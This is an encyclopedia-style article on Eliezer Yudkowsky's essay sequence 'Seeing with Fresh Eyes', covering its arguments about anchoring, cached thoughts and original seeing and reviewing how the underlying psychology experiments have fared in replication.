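# Yudkowsky's "Seeing with Fresh Eyes": anchoring, cached thoughts and original seeing

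## What the essays argue

"Seeing with Fresh Eyes" consists of thirteen short essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American artificial intelligence researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They discuss how whatever is already in a person's mind, such as a number just heard or an opinion picked up years ago, influences what that person thinks next. Yudkowsky holds that this influence is strong and mostly unnoticed, and that the remedy is to look directly at the thing in question and put off answering. The wiki of LessWrong, the community site that now hosts the essays, describes the aim as getting the brain to think about a subject "instead of instantly stopping on the first thought that comes to mind".

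### Publication

Yudkowsky wrote the essays for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. He says in *Overcoming Bias* that he posted on the blog daily from August 2007 to May 2009 because he suspected a daily deadline would make him write faster, and that he later moved the posts to LessWrong to give the new site some content.

LessWrong's archive (2007) dates eight of the thirteen essays to between 10 and 17 October 2007, from "Priming and Contamination" to "Hold Off On Proposing Solutions". "We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think" appeared on 3 October, and LessWrong dates "Stranger Than History" to 1 September and "Anchoring and Adjustment" to 7 September. *Rerunning the Sequences*, a later series in which readers reposted the essays for discussion, dates "The Virtue of Narrowness" to 7 August 2007 and "The Genetic Fallacy" to 11 July 2008.

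The essays' present order comes from *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an ebook MIRI released in 2015. According to its announcement on LessWrong, the book collected 333 essays from Yudkowsky's blog writing of 2006 to 2009, edited and reordered. "Seeing with Fresh Eyes" supplied numbers 87 to 99, in the part on confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, *How to Actually Change Your Mind*. LessWrong's current page for *Seeing with Fresh Eyes* lists only eleven essays, without "The 'Outside the Box' Box" and "How to Seem (and Be) Deep", probably because of a revised edition in 2018. In *Announcing a new edition of “Rationality: From AI to Zombies”* (2018), MIRI reported that it had added, removed or rearranged a fair number of essays, though it did not name these two.

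### From numbers to opinions

The sequence opens with anchoring, in which a number people have just considered pulls their later estimate toward it, even when the number is irrelevant. In Yudkowsky's explanation, people start from the number, adjust away from it step by step, and stop at the first value that seems plausible, which tends to be too close to where they started.

"Priming and Contamination" extends the point from numbers to ideas. People recognize a word faster when it follows one related in meaning, such as "drink" after "water", an effect psychologists call semantic priming. Yudkowsky treats this as a small instance of contamination, in which irrelevant or known-false information influences estimates and decisions. An idea brings to mind facts that fit it, and the person then reasons from a biased selection of facts. "Do We Believe Everything We're Told?" adds that people may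 accept a statement in the act of understanding it, and need further effort to reject it.

These three essays rely on laboratory effects, most of which last for minutes. The essays that follow are about opinions that people hold for years. Yudkowsky extends the laboratory effects to these opinions by analogy, so the claim that they have a lasting effect on such opinions needs its own evidence.

### Cached thoughts

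Yudkowsky's *Cached Thoughts* (2007) begins with how slowly neurons fire. Most fire 10 to 20 times a second, and the maximum is about 200. Neurologists therefore have a "hundred-step rule": any operation they attribute to the brain must finish in at most 100 sequential steps, though any number of neurons can work in parallel at each step. At 200 firings a second, 100 steps take half a second.

Yudkowsky reasons that a programmer who had to work with a hundred billion processors as slow as neurons would rely heavily on caching, which means storing the result of a computation and looking it up later instead of computing it again. He calls it "a good guess" that most human cognition consists of such lookups. A cached thought is an answer recalled from memory, often taken from someone else, rather than worked out afresh.

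This argument about the brain is only suggestive. The rule limits what can happen in a quick response, but someone who spends an afternoon on a problem has tens of thousands of half-seconds. Slow neurons can also compute something new in a short time, since many of them can share the work. In the comments on the essay, one reader asked what a machine could do with plenty of processors and almost no time, and another pointed to NC, a class of problems that very many processors can solve together in few steps. The rest of the sequence needs only the weaker and easier-to-accept claim that people often repeat a stored answer without checking it.

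Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a story he had once read and could not find again. A man's know-it-all neighbour remarked in passing that the best way to remove a chimney was to knock out the fireplace, wait for the bricks to drop down a level, knock those out, and repeat. Years later the man remembered this advice and used it on his own chimney, with bad results. He then appeared in the comments and said where he had published the story. His version, *Brick by Brick* in Fine Homebuilding, adds a detail that strengthens the example. He had avoided most of the neighbour's dubious advice, but he had accepted this idea as a novice and "never reconsidered" it. By the time he came to the chimney, he had enough building experience that he could have known better.

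Yudkowsky suspects that the man would have examined the plan more critically if he had thought of it himself. The story doesn't show whether he would have, and people are often fond of their own ideas.

The other examples are opinions. Some sceptics concede that nobody can prove or disprove a religion by factual evidence, and Yudkowsky answers that this is wrong under probability theory. An observation is evidence about a claim whenever it is more or less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If a religion implies that prayer heals the sick, then recoveries and deaths among the sick count for or against it. He adds that the concession misdescribes believers, since a mother who asks God to heal her daughter's cancer does not think her faith is forbidden to have visible effects. A religion that predicts nothing at all would escape the argument, but Yudkowsky thinks, based on the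 example of the praying mother, that few people hold such a religion.

In his next example, Yudkowsky gives the word "death" as a prompt, which readers are to complete with "gives meaning to life". He also describes talking to kind and decent people about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and hearing that maybe the species does not deserve to survive. The same people would never shoot their own child, who belongs to the species. The existential risk example gives the most usable test of all his examples, because the speaker's words clash with everything else the speaker values, and one can notice such a clash without knowing where the words came from.

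Several readers defended the thought about death. One traced it through Hegel, Heidegger and Jonas, and replied that it should be judged on whether it is good, not on whether it is cached. The objection is sound but incomplete, and Yudkowsky grants in the essay that there may be no better answer than the standard one. He returned to the issue nine months later in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), arguing that it is a mistake to attack a belief for its origin when independent evidence has settled the matter. Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, for example, but independent evidence has since confirmed it. Without such evidence, a bad source is still a good reason for doubt.

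### Originality and looking directly

In *The "Outside the Box" Box* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that trying to be original also fails to free people from stock answers, because they have a stock answer for what originality looks like. People who urge others to think outside the box usually also tell them which ideas count as outside it. His lead example is the enthusiasm for neural networks among people outside AI. Nonconformists dress alike for a similar reason, since a tortured artist who does not wear black may not be recognised as one.

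Yudkowsky distinguishes novelty from quality. Every improvement is a change, but most changes improve nothing, and 2 + 2 = 4 is true however many people believe it. He thinks that someone who sets out to build an original mousetrap rather than an optimal one nearly always wants to look original. Looking original depends on comparison with other people, so the inventor chooses whatever his friends already recognise as daring. People who aim at truth or good design may arrive at something new along the way.

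Venture capital, another of his examples, complicates this. He reports that most investors at any moment chase the kind of company that went public six months earlier, even though they have a financial motive to avoid the crowd, because rival companies may be building the same product or other investors may be bidding up the start-up's price. The investor Steve Jurvetson told him that two partners at his firm could approve an investment of up to $1.5 million, and that the firm turned down any idea that all the partners liked. The second rule makes sense because an investment is worth less when everyone wants it. Novelty is therefore part of an investment's quality, and the essay's principle holds best for questions, such as those in arithmetic, whose answers do not depend on how many people have found them.

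Two companion essays apply the idea to conversation and to forecasting. In "How to Seem (and Be) Deep", Yudkowsky says people can seem deep by explaining a coherent view that is new to their listeners, but must think for themselves to be deep. In "Stranger Than History", he asks readers to imagine describing the present to someone from 1900, and to expect the next hundred years to bring things that would sound just as absurd to us now.

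Yudkowsky's *Original Seeing* (2007) presents the remedy almost entirely through a passage from Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*. A student in Bozeman, Montana, wants to write a 500-word essay about the United States but can't think of anything to say. Her teacher narrows the topic to Bozeman and then to its main street, but she still can't write anything and comes back in tears. Angry, he tells her to write about the front of the opera house, starting with the upper left-hand brick. She sits in the hamburger stand across the street and starts writing about the first brick, finds by the third that she can't stop, and hands in a 5,000-word essay.

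Pirsig explains that the student had been trying to repeat things she had heard, and could recall nothing about Bozeman worth repeating. Nobody had ever told her anything about that brick, so she had to look at it. Original seeing means describing what one observes directly rather than what one has heard about it.

Readers have disagreed over the lesson, and many take it as advice to overcome writer's block by choosing a smaller subject. The story gives some support to Pirsig's view, because a smaller subject failed twice and helped only when no ready-made phrases came with it. A commenter's parallel from the drawing teacher Betty Edwards also supports him. Her students drew the symbols they had practised instead of the objects in front of them, but could copy a picture accurately when she turned it upside down. Turning the picture over made the familiar symbols useless without making the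 picture any smaller.

Yudkowsky says that he does not know whether Pirsig's story is based on reality, but that it is true either way. Even if the events happened, they show less than his argument needs. The student complained that she had nothing to say, and writing 5,000 words solved that problem. The man with the chimney had a false belief, which writing more would not have corrected. Many of the opinions in "Cached Thoughts" also concern matters that nobody can observe directly and describe, as the student did. For those, *The Virtue of Narrowness* (2007) offers a closer equivalent to her exercise. Yudkowsky writes there that more can be said about one apple than about all the apples in the world, and he praises Newton for explaining only gravity and leaving money and the circulation of the blood to others.

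The other half of the remedy is to delay proposing answers. In "We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think", Yudkowsky argues that people seldom leave an answer once they lean towards it. "Hold Off On Proposing Solutions" therefore recommends the psychologist Norman Maier's edict that a group should discuss a problem thoroughly before anyone proposes a solution.

### Nobody can rethink everything

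The main objection is that advice to stop and think can apply to only a tiny share of what anyone believes. It rests on Yudkowsky's own claim in "Cached Thoughts" that no one can think fast enough to work out the wisdom of a hunter-gatherer tribe in one lifetime, let alone that of a literate civilisation.

One commenter proposed dividing the work of rechecking beliefs. If 100 people each recheck 10 beliefs, with no overlap, the group covers 1,000. If 1 recheck in 100 gives a result different from the stored belief, the group has only 10 differences to share. Each member therefore gets the benefit of 1,000 rechecks by doing 10 and receiving about 10 messages.

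The arithmetic is right, but the result holds only if the members coordinate to avoid overlap and start with the same beliefs. If each person instead picked 10 of the 1,000 beliefs at random, the group would cover about 634 on average (1,000 × (1 − 0.99^100)), and in practice many people would probably pick the same few notorious examples. A second commenter doubted that the members share the same beliefs, since every mind stores different things. A third replied that millions of other people share almost any belief a person holds.

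A harder problem is that a different result may not be a better one. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 beliefs are false, and a recheck goes wrong 1 time in 100. The group will catch about 10 real errors but also "correct" about 10 of the 990 true beliefs, so half the messages will be mistaken. If rechecks go wrong 5 times in 100, mistaken messages will outnumber sound ones by about five to one. Rethinking religion or the value of life from scratch surely goes wrong more often than 5 times in 100.

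The group could protect itself by having several members recheck each reported difference. This adds little work, but it helps only if their errors are independent. People who learned from the same teachers and read the same blog will tend to make the same mistakes, and someone who recalls the stored answer but believes he has rethought it will report agreement, which makes the error look confirmed. Yudkowsky's theory also predicts that members who hear the new answer before they work on the question will lean towards it, so the exchange will replace old cached thoughts with new ones. To avoid this, they would have to do their own rechecking before reading the messages. He ends "Cached Thoughts" with a similar warning, that the phrase "cached thoughts" is now in the reader's head, ready to come out whenever someone says something silly.

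Another reader, whom Yudkowsky addressed as mtraven, drew the opposite conclusion from the brain's slowness. If people can reason so little from first principles, mtraven argued, they ought to respect ideas that have stood the test of time, and the essay amounts to a case for Edmund Burke's kind of conservatism. Yudkowsky asked in reply where ancient wisdom came from, if not from people who thought. Another commenter pointed out in response that an idea adopted for bad reasons may survive because it works, and that rethinking it can recover the original reasons but not the information contained in its survival. The commenter allowed that some ideas survive like parasites, without benefiting anyone who holds them.

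The remaining question is which beliefs to check when effort is limited. Yudkowsky gives part of the answer in "The Genetic Fallacy", where he advises people to suspect ideas they got from suspicious sources and warns that real reconsideration takes "a convulsive effort". If many people have held a belief for a long time, that is some reason to leave it alone, while an expensive or irreversible action is a reason to check the belief behind it. By these standards, the neighbour's method for chimneys clearly needed checking, because the owner had mostly avoided his other advice and a mistake would mean bricks falling into the house.

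## Experiments on anchoring and priming

The claim that a first number or image shapes later judgments rests on laboratory experiments, most of them published between 1974 and 2001. Researchers have since repeated several of these with thousands of participants. The results support Yudkowsky's claims that a number in a question influences people's answers and that people recognize a word faster after seeing a related one. They give little support to his broader claim that a brief glimpse of something can determine a judgment.

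### The original anchoring experiments

Yudkowsky's *Anchoring and Adjustment* (2007) begins with an experiment from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that received 10 and 45% in the group that received 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

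Tversky and Kahneman told participants to reach their estimate by moving up or down from the number on the wheel, which favoured this result and which Yudkowsky leaves out. The experiment shows that people who start from an arbitrary number move too little, but not that they would have started there unprompted. Later experimenters have found anchoring without this instruction. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who runs a version in class with a random number printed on a slip of paper, commented on Yudkowsky's essay that the demonstration works, though with smaller effects.

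In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, and those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the difference to students multiplying the first few numbers and guessing upward from there. The first four numbers give 24 in ascending order and 1,680 in descending order, so the second group would have started from a much higher number. Unlike the number on the wheel, this anchor is relevant, since it is part of the calculation.

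Yudkowsky's most extreme example comes from Strack and Mussweiler's *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997). They asked German students whether Einstein first visited the United States before or after a given year, then asked them to estimate the year of the visit (1921). The given year was plausible for some students (1905 or 1939) and absurd for others (1215 or 1992). Yudkowsky reports that the absurd years had just as large an effect as the plausible ones. Strack and Mussweiler drew that conclusion from eight questions combined, including the length of a whale and Gandhi's age. Across the 67 students they analysed, high and low anchors produced answers 0.17 standard deviations apart when the anchors were plausible and 0.42 apart when they were absurd. The difference between the gaps was not statistically significant.

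### Two explanations

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and move away from it until they reach a plausible answer. Suppose someone would accept any figure between 20% and 40% for the percentage of UN countries that are African. If she starts from 65%, she rejects it as too high and moves down until she reaches 40%. If she starts from 10%, she moves up and stops at 20%, even though her knowledge is the same.

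Strack and Mussweiler objected that this works only when the anchor lies outside the plausible range. They cited an experiment in which people saw prices from $65,900 to $83,900 and then estimated the value of a house listed at $74,900. All of those prices were plausible, so participants had no need to adjust away from them, yet the prices still influenced their estimates.

Their alternative, selective accessibility, attributes the bias to the comparison. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines a river of that length and recalls facts that fit, for example that the Mississippi runs most of the way from the northern to the southern border of the United States. With an anchor of 200 miles, the person might think only of the stretch that crosses Louisiana. When the person then estimates the actual length, these facts are the easiest to recall,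 so they bias the estimate without any adjustment from the anchor.

Strack and Mussweiler tested whether the facts mattered, and not just the number, by sometimes changing the dimension between questions. For example, students compared the height of the Brandenburg Gate with 150 or 25 metres, then estimated either its height or its width. High and low anchors produced answers 1.75 standard deviations apart when both questions concerned the same dimension, but only 0.24 apart when the dimension changed. The number alone should have affected both answers, but facts about height are little help in judging width. Each condition had only eight students, so the exact figures are unreliable.

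Yudkowsky describes a more direct test in his October 2007 essay *Priming and Contamination*. Mussweiler and Strack asked some participants whether the annual mean temperature in Germany was higher or lower than 5°C, and asked others the same question about 20°C. In a word-recognition task afterwards, the first group was faster with words such as "cold" and "snow", and the second was faster with "hot" and "sun".

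Selective accessibility explains absurd anchors less well, including 1215 in Yudkowsky's most memorable example. People can reject 1215 without recalling anything about Einstein, so the comparison should leave few relevant facts in mind. Consistent with this, Strack and Mussweiler found that students given an absurd anchor compared faster but took longer to produce an estimate. Strack and Mussweiler suggested that people may then adjust to the edge of the plausible range, or test whether the edge itself could be right.

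Yudkowsky's September essay had presented adjustment as the current theory. A commenter with the username Unnamed told him he was "a few years behind" and described work by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, published from 2001 onwards, which supported roles for both adjustment and contamination. For example, most people asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest think of 212°F themselves, then adjust downward because they know water boils at a lower temperature at altitude. In Epley and Gilovich's experiments, people moved further from such self-generated anchors when they had a financial incentive, had received a warning, or enjoyed careful thinking. These factors made no difference when the experimenter supplied the anchor. Yudkowsky thanked the commenter, and his October essay gives the newer account, in which people adjust mainly from numbers they generate themselves and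 most other anchoring comes from contamination.

### Which anchors still work

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest test of ordinary anchoring. It was the first of the "Many Labs" projects, in which dozens of laboratories run identical experiments, and it had 6,344 participants in 36 samples. They estimated the population of Chicago, the height of Everest, the distance from San Francisco to New York and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Before each estimate, they saw a number that was far too high or far too low. The anchors had a significant effect on all four questions in every sample.

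Psychologists often measure such effects by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Klein and colleagues found values between 1.17, for the distance to New York, and 2.42, for the number of births. The figure for the original 1995 study was 0.93, but that study had a different design and the figure is an average over 15 questions, so the higher values do not show that anchoring is stronger than people thought.

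The replication also changed the task in a way that matters for Yudkowsky's argument. The original researchers asked participants whether each quantity was above or below the anchor, whereas Klein and colleagues told participants the answer, for example that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet. The statement is true, but someone who knows little about mountains could reasonably infer from it that Everest is much lower than 29,000 feet. The result shows that people rely heavily on a number offered to them as information, but it does not test whether irrelevant numbers influence them as much.

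The evidence is much weaker for numbers that merely happen to be present. In 2008, Clayton Critcher and Gilovich asked 207 people to predict what share of a new phone's sales would be in the United States. The average answer was 58.1% when the phone was called P97 and 51.9% when it was called P17. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 6,826 people and found averages of 49.9% and 49.0%, an effect size (*d*) of 0.04 compared with 0.30 in the original. The original researchers had worried that the number keys on a computer keyboard might interfere, but the 1,112 participants who answered on paper showed no effect either.

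Replications have had mixed results for random numbers that people must consider. In a well-known 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for goods such as a bottle of wine. The students then named the most they would pay, and those with higher digits named higher prices. A Swedish study found much the same in 2010, but Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only "very weak anchoring effects" for ordinary goods and none for lotteries, according to their abstract as quoted in the blog post *Replicating anchoring effects*.

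Fudenberg's team and another team that found no effect in 2020 both rolled dice in front of participants. Perhaps people ignore a number when they can see that it is random, but suspect that an experimenter who asks about their identity number has a reason. However, Tversky and Kahneman's wheel was visibly random too, and it still influenced estimates. In a similar experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, about a third of participants said they thought the anchor was informative, but it influenced them less than it influenced the others. Nobody has yet explained why some random anchors work and others fail.

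Yudkowsky's example from everyday life is a shop sign reading "Limit 12 per customer". He writes that studies have shown that such signs make people buy more, and cites a 1998 paper by Brian Wansink, Robert Kent and Stephen Hoch. In 2018 Cornell University, which Wansink had joined after that paper appeared, found that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting research data. The 1998 result may still be true, but the misconduct is a good reason not to rely on it until other researchers have confirmed it. Even if the signs work, contamination may not be the reason. As a commenter pointed out, a shopper who doesn't know the usual price may infer from a limit that the offer is unusually good.

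### The explanations have fared worse than the effect

Yudkowsky's October account depends on Epley and Gilovich's division between self-generated and supplied anchors, which has not held up well. *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* (2022) describes three replications with a total of 653 participants. Anchoring appeared again, but a warning, a distracting mental task and a liking for careful thought had no detectable effect on either kind of anchoring. Psychologists had posited two processes partly because these factors seemed to affect the two kinds differently.

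Later research has also cast doubt on selective accessibility. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) found no evidence for the process in five experiments, four using a test that earlier researchers had used to detect it and one using a different method. They were trying to reproduce a result from a 2000 paper, *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, whereas Yudkowsky cites a 1999 review for the German temperature experiment. Their failures weaken the theory behind that experiment, but they do not show that people who considered 5°C were no faster with "snow".

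Other tests of the theory have had mixed results. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reasoned that an anchor should have no effect if it brings to mind only what the final question would have brought to mind anyway. Their results, from questions about temperatures in New York, supported the theory. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, participants compared something with an anchor and then named an example of the same category. Under the theory, a high anchor should have brought high examples to mind, but it did not.

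Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) overstate the evidence when they conclude, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, that research has already falsified selective accessibility. Harris and colleagues concluded that some of the earlier tests had a shaky theoretical basis and advised against using them. If a test is a poor guide to whether the process is at work, a negative result is weaker evidence against the theory.

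Röseler and colleagues then tested adjustment itself. They assume that a person moves away from the anchor in steps of equal length *s*, pauses for a time *p* before each step, and takes at most *n* steps. After time *t*, the person has moved

*s* × ⌊*t*/*p*⌋ while *t* is less than *n* × *p*, and *s* × *n* from then on,

where ⌊*t*/*p*⌋ is the number of complete pauses so far. Suppose the steps are 5 percentage points, the pauses last one second and the person takes at most four steps. After two and a half seconds she has moved 10 points, and after four seconds she has moved 20 and stops. Cutting her off early should therefore leave her estimate closer to the anchor.

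In four experiments with 898 participants, time pressure had no such effect. The first, on the lengths of rivers, was a weak test because people with a time limit answered faster but did not report feeling more hurried. The fourth was a better test. Its 368 participants saw a high or low number for questions such as the top speed of a house cat, and those with a seven-second limit took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 seconds for the rest. The anchors had a large effect overall, and the time limit did not significantly change it. However, people in a hurry might take the same steps more quickly, which would hide the effect of time pressure.

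Röseler and colleagues propose discarding the current version of the adjustment model. But they supplied the anchor in all four experiments, and Yudkowsky's October essay had already given up adjustment as the main explanation for supplied anchors. Their results don't show whether people adjust from a number they thought of themselves, as they might when estimating the boiling point of water on Everest. The dispute matters more for Yudkowsky's wider argument than for practical purposes. People can guard against a misleading number without knowing how it misleads them, but Yudkowsky needs selective accessibility, or something like it, to extend his argument from numbers to ideas, because an opinion has no scale along which to adjust.

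### From recognising words to forming opinions

Semantic priming, in which people recognise a word faster after a related one, is well established. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) reports the effect in a study of 19 languages and 25,163 participants, though its size varied. According to the study's publication record, the journal accepted the research plan in 2022, which limits the researchers' freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

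"Priming and Contamination" draws a much larger conclusion from this effect. Yudkowsky writes that a single fleeting image can be enough to speed up the recognition of associated words, and that it is also enough to start confirmation bias. After one quick flash, he says, "the bottom line is already decided". Reading a word slightly faster is very different from settling on an opinion, and the essay cites no experiment that links the two.

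In the usual account of semantic priming, activation fades as it spreads to more distant associations. *On the other side of the mirror* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the word "nurse", which strongly activates "doctor" but only weakly activates "uniform". An opinion about a complicated subject draws on many associations, most of them far from any one image, which is a reason to doubt that a single image would affect the opinion much.

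Another objection, from a reader of the essay, is that an idea should prime everything related to it, including the arguments against it. A second commenter replied that compatible information gets a stronger boost, and pointed to the German temperature question, where 5°C primes "cold" more than "hot". This is a fair answer for temperatures but less convincing for opinions, because a familiar opinion often comes to mind with the standard argument against it.

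The first Many Labs project included two experiments that come close to testing Yudkowsky's conclusion. In one, American participants guessed the time of day in four photographs, two of which showed an American flag for half the participants, and then answered questions about politics. In the other, people answered questions about whether society is fair after seeing a page with or without a faint picture of $100 bills in the background. The original studies had found that the flag made people more conservative (*d* = 0.50) and that the money made them more supportive of the existing system (*d* = 0.80). Many Labs found effects of 0.03 for the flag and −0.02 for the money, with 4,896 and 6,333 participants, even though people saw the images for longer than a flash.

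The best-known failed replication in this area concerns behaviour priming, the claim that subtle cues change what people do. John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported in 1996 that students walked more slowly down a corridor after reading words associated with old age. Doyen, Klein and colleagues timed a larger group automatically and found no such effect (*Behavioral Priming*, 2012). They then led half of their experimenters to expect slow walking and half to expect the opposite, and the primed participants walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected it. They concluded that priming and the experimenters' expectations both played a part.

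Bargh replied that two other laboratories had replicated his result, one mainly among self-conscious people and the other mainly among people who like the elderly. Andrew Gelman objected in *Priming Effects Replicate Just Fine, Thanks* (2016) that each new study had found the effect in a different subgroup, and that researchers who can choose among many subgroups will often find a significant result by chance.

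Yudkowsky's essay does not cite the walking study, so the study's failure to replicate does not weaken his evidence. It matters more for what other LessWrong writers wrote about priming. Scott Alexander's 2009 post "Never Leave Your Room" extended the idea from judgments to behavior, using an experiment in which people who had seen business objects such as briefcases behaved more competitively in a bargaining game. LessWrong has since warned on its *Priming* page that the replication crisis of the 2010s "heavily hit" this literature.

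## Evidence that first answers stick and that delay helps

Yudkowsky's advice to delay an answer depends, rather than on priming, on the claims that people tend to accept what they are told and that they rarely abandon an answer once they lean towards it. Most of his evidence for both claims is from small psychology studies done around 1990.

### Believing what one reads

In *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (2007), Yudkowsky relies on the work of the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who tested a disagreement between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people first understand a statement and then judge whether it is true. Spinoza thought that people accept a statement as part of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes an extra step.

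Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two views to libraries. In Descartes's library, the librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so anyone can see that an untagged book hasn't been checked. In Spinoza's library, only fiction gets a tag, so a new novel looks like nonfiction until someone reads it. The two systems give the same results if the librarian has time to finish. If the librarian is interrupted, Spinoza's system leaves some novels looking like nonfiction, but it doesn't make nonfiction look like fiction.

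To create such an interruption, Gilbert and his colleagues told 35 students that they were learning Hopi vocabulary. The students read 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the supposed Hopi word was nonsense. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. In a later test, they correctly identified 55% of the false statements when nothing had interrupted them, but only 35% when a tone had. For true statements the figures were 55% and 58%.

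Spinoza's view predicts this asymmetry, but the evidence is thin because each student saw only two interrupted false statements. The share of false statements that students called true rose from 21% to 33%, which fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.067).

In 1993 Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone used a more realistic task. People read crime reports with the false statements printed in red, and then recommended a prison sentence. Some were distracted by also having to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. They recommended about 11 years when the false details made the crime worse and about 6 years when they made it milder. For undistracted readers, the difference was only about a year.

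Later researchers have questioned whether these results show that people believe by default. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov pointed out in 2005 that some statements are uninformative when false. We learn little about someone from hearing that they do not walk barefoot to work, but more from hearing that they do not own a television. The researchers found that interruption made people misremember false statements as true only when the falsehood was uninformative. Gilbert's vocabulary statements have this problem too, because a student who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor still does not know what a twyrin is. Marion Vorms and colleagues reported in 2022 that the plausibility of the statements also matters.

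Guessing is another problem. Suppose a student remembers the labels on half of the true statements and half of the false ones, and guesses "true" 70% of the time for the rest. She will get 85% of the true statements right but only 65% of the false ones, although she remembers both equally well. Gilbert and his colleagues considered this possibility and found that students leaned towards "false" when asked about statements they had never seen. Students were also no slower to answer about interrupted statements, although they might have been slower if they were unsure. But people may guess differently about a statement they recognise than about a new one.

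Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, showed 208 people 60 claims about invented brands, most with a badge marking the claim as true or false. They used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. If only false claims get a mental tag, people should remember the "false" badges better. In the group that saw mostly true claims, the estimated chance of remembering the badge on a claim they recognised was 62% for true claims and 66% for false ones. In the group that saw mostly false claims, it was 61% and 57%. Neither difference was significant. Nadarevic and Bell published their analysis plan in advance, and they cite several earlier experiments that also found equally good memory for truth and falsity after allowing for guessing.

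But they did not distract anyone, so their result is stronger evidence against the tagging theory than against the crime-report experiment. Distracted people probably do sometimes act on information that has just been labeled false. That is a good reason to avoid judging important claims while doing something else, but it is much weaker than the claim that people believe everything they are told.

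### Predicting one's own choices

*We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think* (2007) rests mainly on an informal study by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who asked 24 colleagues with two job offers how likely they were to choose each one. On average they gave the likelier job a 66% chance, but only one took the job they had rated less likely. Yudkowsky concluded that once he could guess what his answer would be, he had probably already decided. He added that people can usually guess their answer within half a second of hearing the question.

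The small sample is not the main difficulty, because chance is unlikely to explain the result. If each person had a 34% chance of taking the less likely job, about eight of the 24 should have done so, and the probability that at most one would is less than 1 in 1,000. The colleagues were clearly more predictable than their answers suggested.

The reason is less clear. An early version of the paper, included in Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), calls the observation "suggestive but not conclusive". People may enjoy feeling free to choose, or may not want to sound too sure. Griffin and Tversky's own explanation is that people report how strongly the arguments favor an option instead of how likely they are to choose it. Someone who finds the case for one job twice as strong says "two to one", but she will almost certainly take that job unless her view changes a great deal.

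On this account, she may still examine both contracts carefully and find nothing that changes her mind. The colleagues had presumably been weighing their offers for some time, so the study doesn't support the half-second figure. No one checked whether they chose the better job, and a first answer doesn't need a remedy if it sticks because it is right.

Other studies of self-prediction differ on the direction of the error. Griffin and Tversky asked 60 Stanford students to predict their answers to a poll on social and political questions, then gave them the poll a couple of months later. They also had 25 students predict their own moves in a game where each player could cooperate with a partner or try to exploit them. Robert Vallone, Griffin and two colleagues asked 92 students to predict what they would do later in the academic year.

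| What people predicted | People | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which job they would take | 24 | 66% | 96% |
| Their answers to an opinion poll | 60 | 81% | 87% |
| Their moves in a game | 25 | 84% | 81% |
| Their actions during the academic year | 92 | 79% | 69% |

People changed course less often than they expected in the first two cases, about as often in the third, and more often in the fourth. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports overconfidence of roughly 10 to 15 percent across a series of experiments on predictions about oneself and others. Tversky suggests that familiarity explains the difference, since people form strong impressions of unfamiliar situations from little evidence. The title of Yudkowsky's essay may therefore hold for choices people have already thought about at length, but it is wrong as a general rule.

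Klein and O'Brien's *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018) better supports his underlying worry. In seven studies, on subjects that included evaluating peers and possible marriage partners, people overestimated how much evidence they and others would look at before reaching a conclusion. As a result, people pay too much for long trial periods, because they make up their minds well before the trial ends. The FORRT database lists one replication of the paper, which succeeded. It was part of a 2024 project in which only 14 of 26 replications found a significant effect in the original direction.

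These studies are about how soon people decide, which matters more for Yudkowsky's advice than how well people predict a later choice. An early decision can still be a good one, just as one spoonful can be enough to tell that a soup is too salty.

### Maier's edict

Delay might help if people decide too soon. Yudkowsky's *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* opens with a quotation from the psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1988 book *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*. Dawes says Maier noticed that groups propose solutions as soon as they begin to discuss a problem. They then discuss the merits of those proposals, members become attached to their own, and nobody suggests better ones. Maier's rule of discussing the problem "as thoroughly as possible" before proposing solutions is meant to prevent this.

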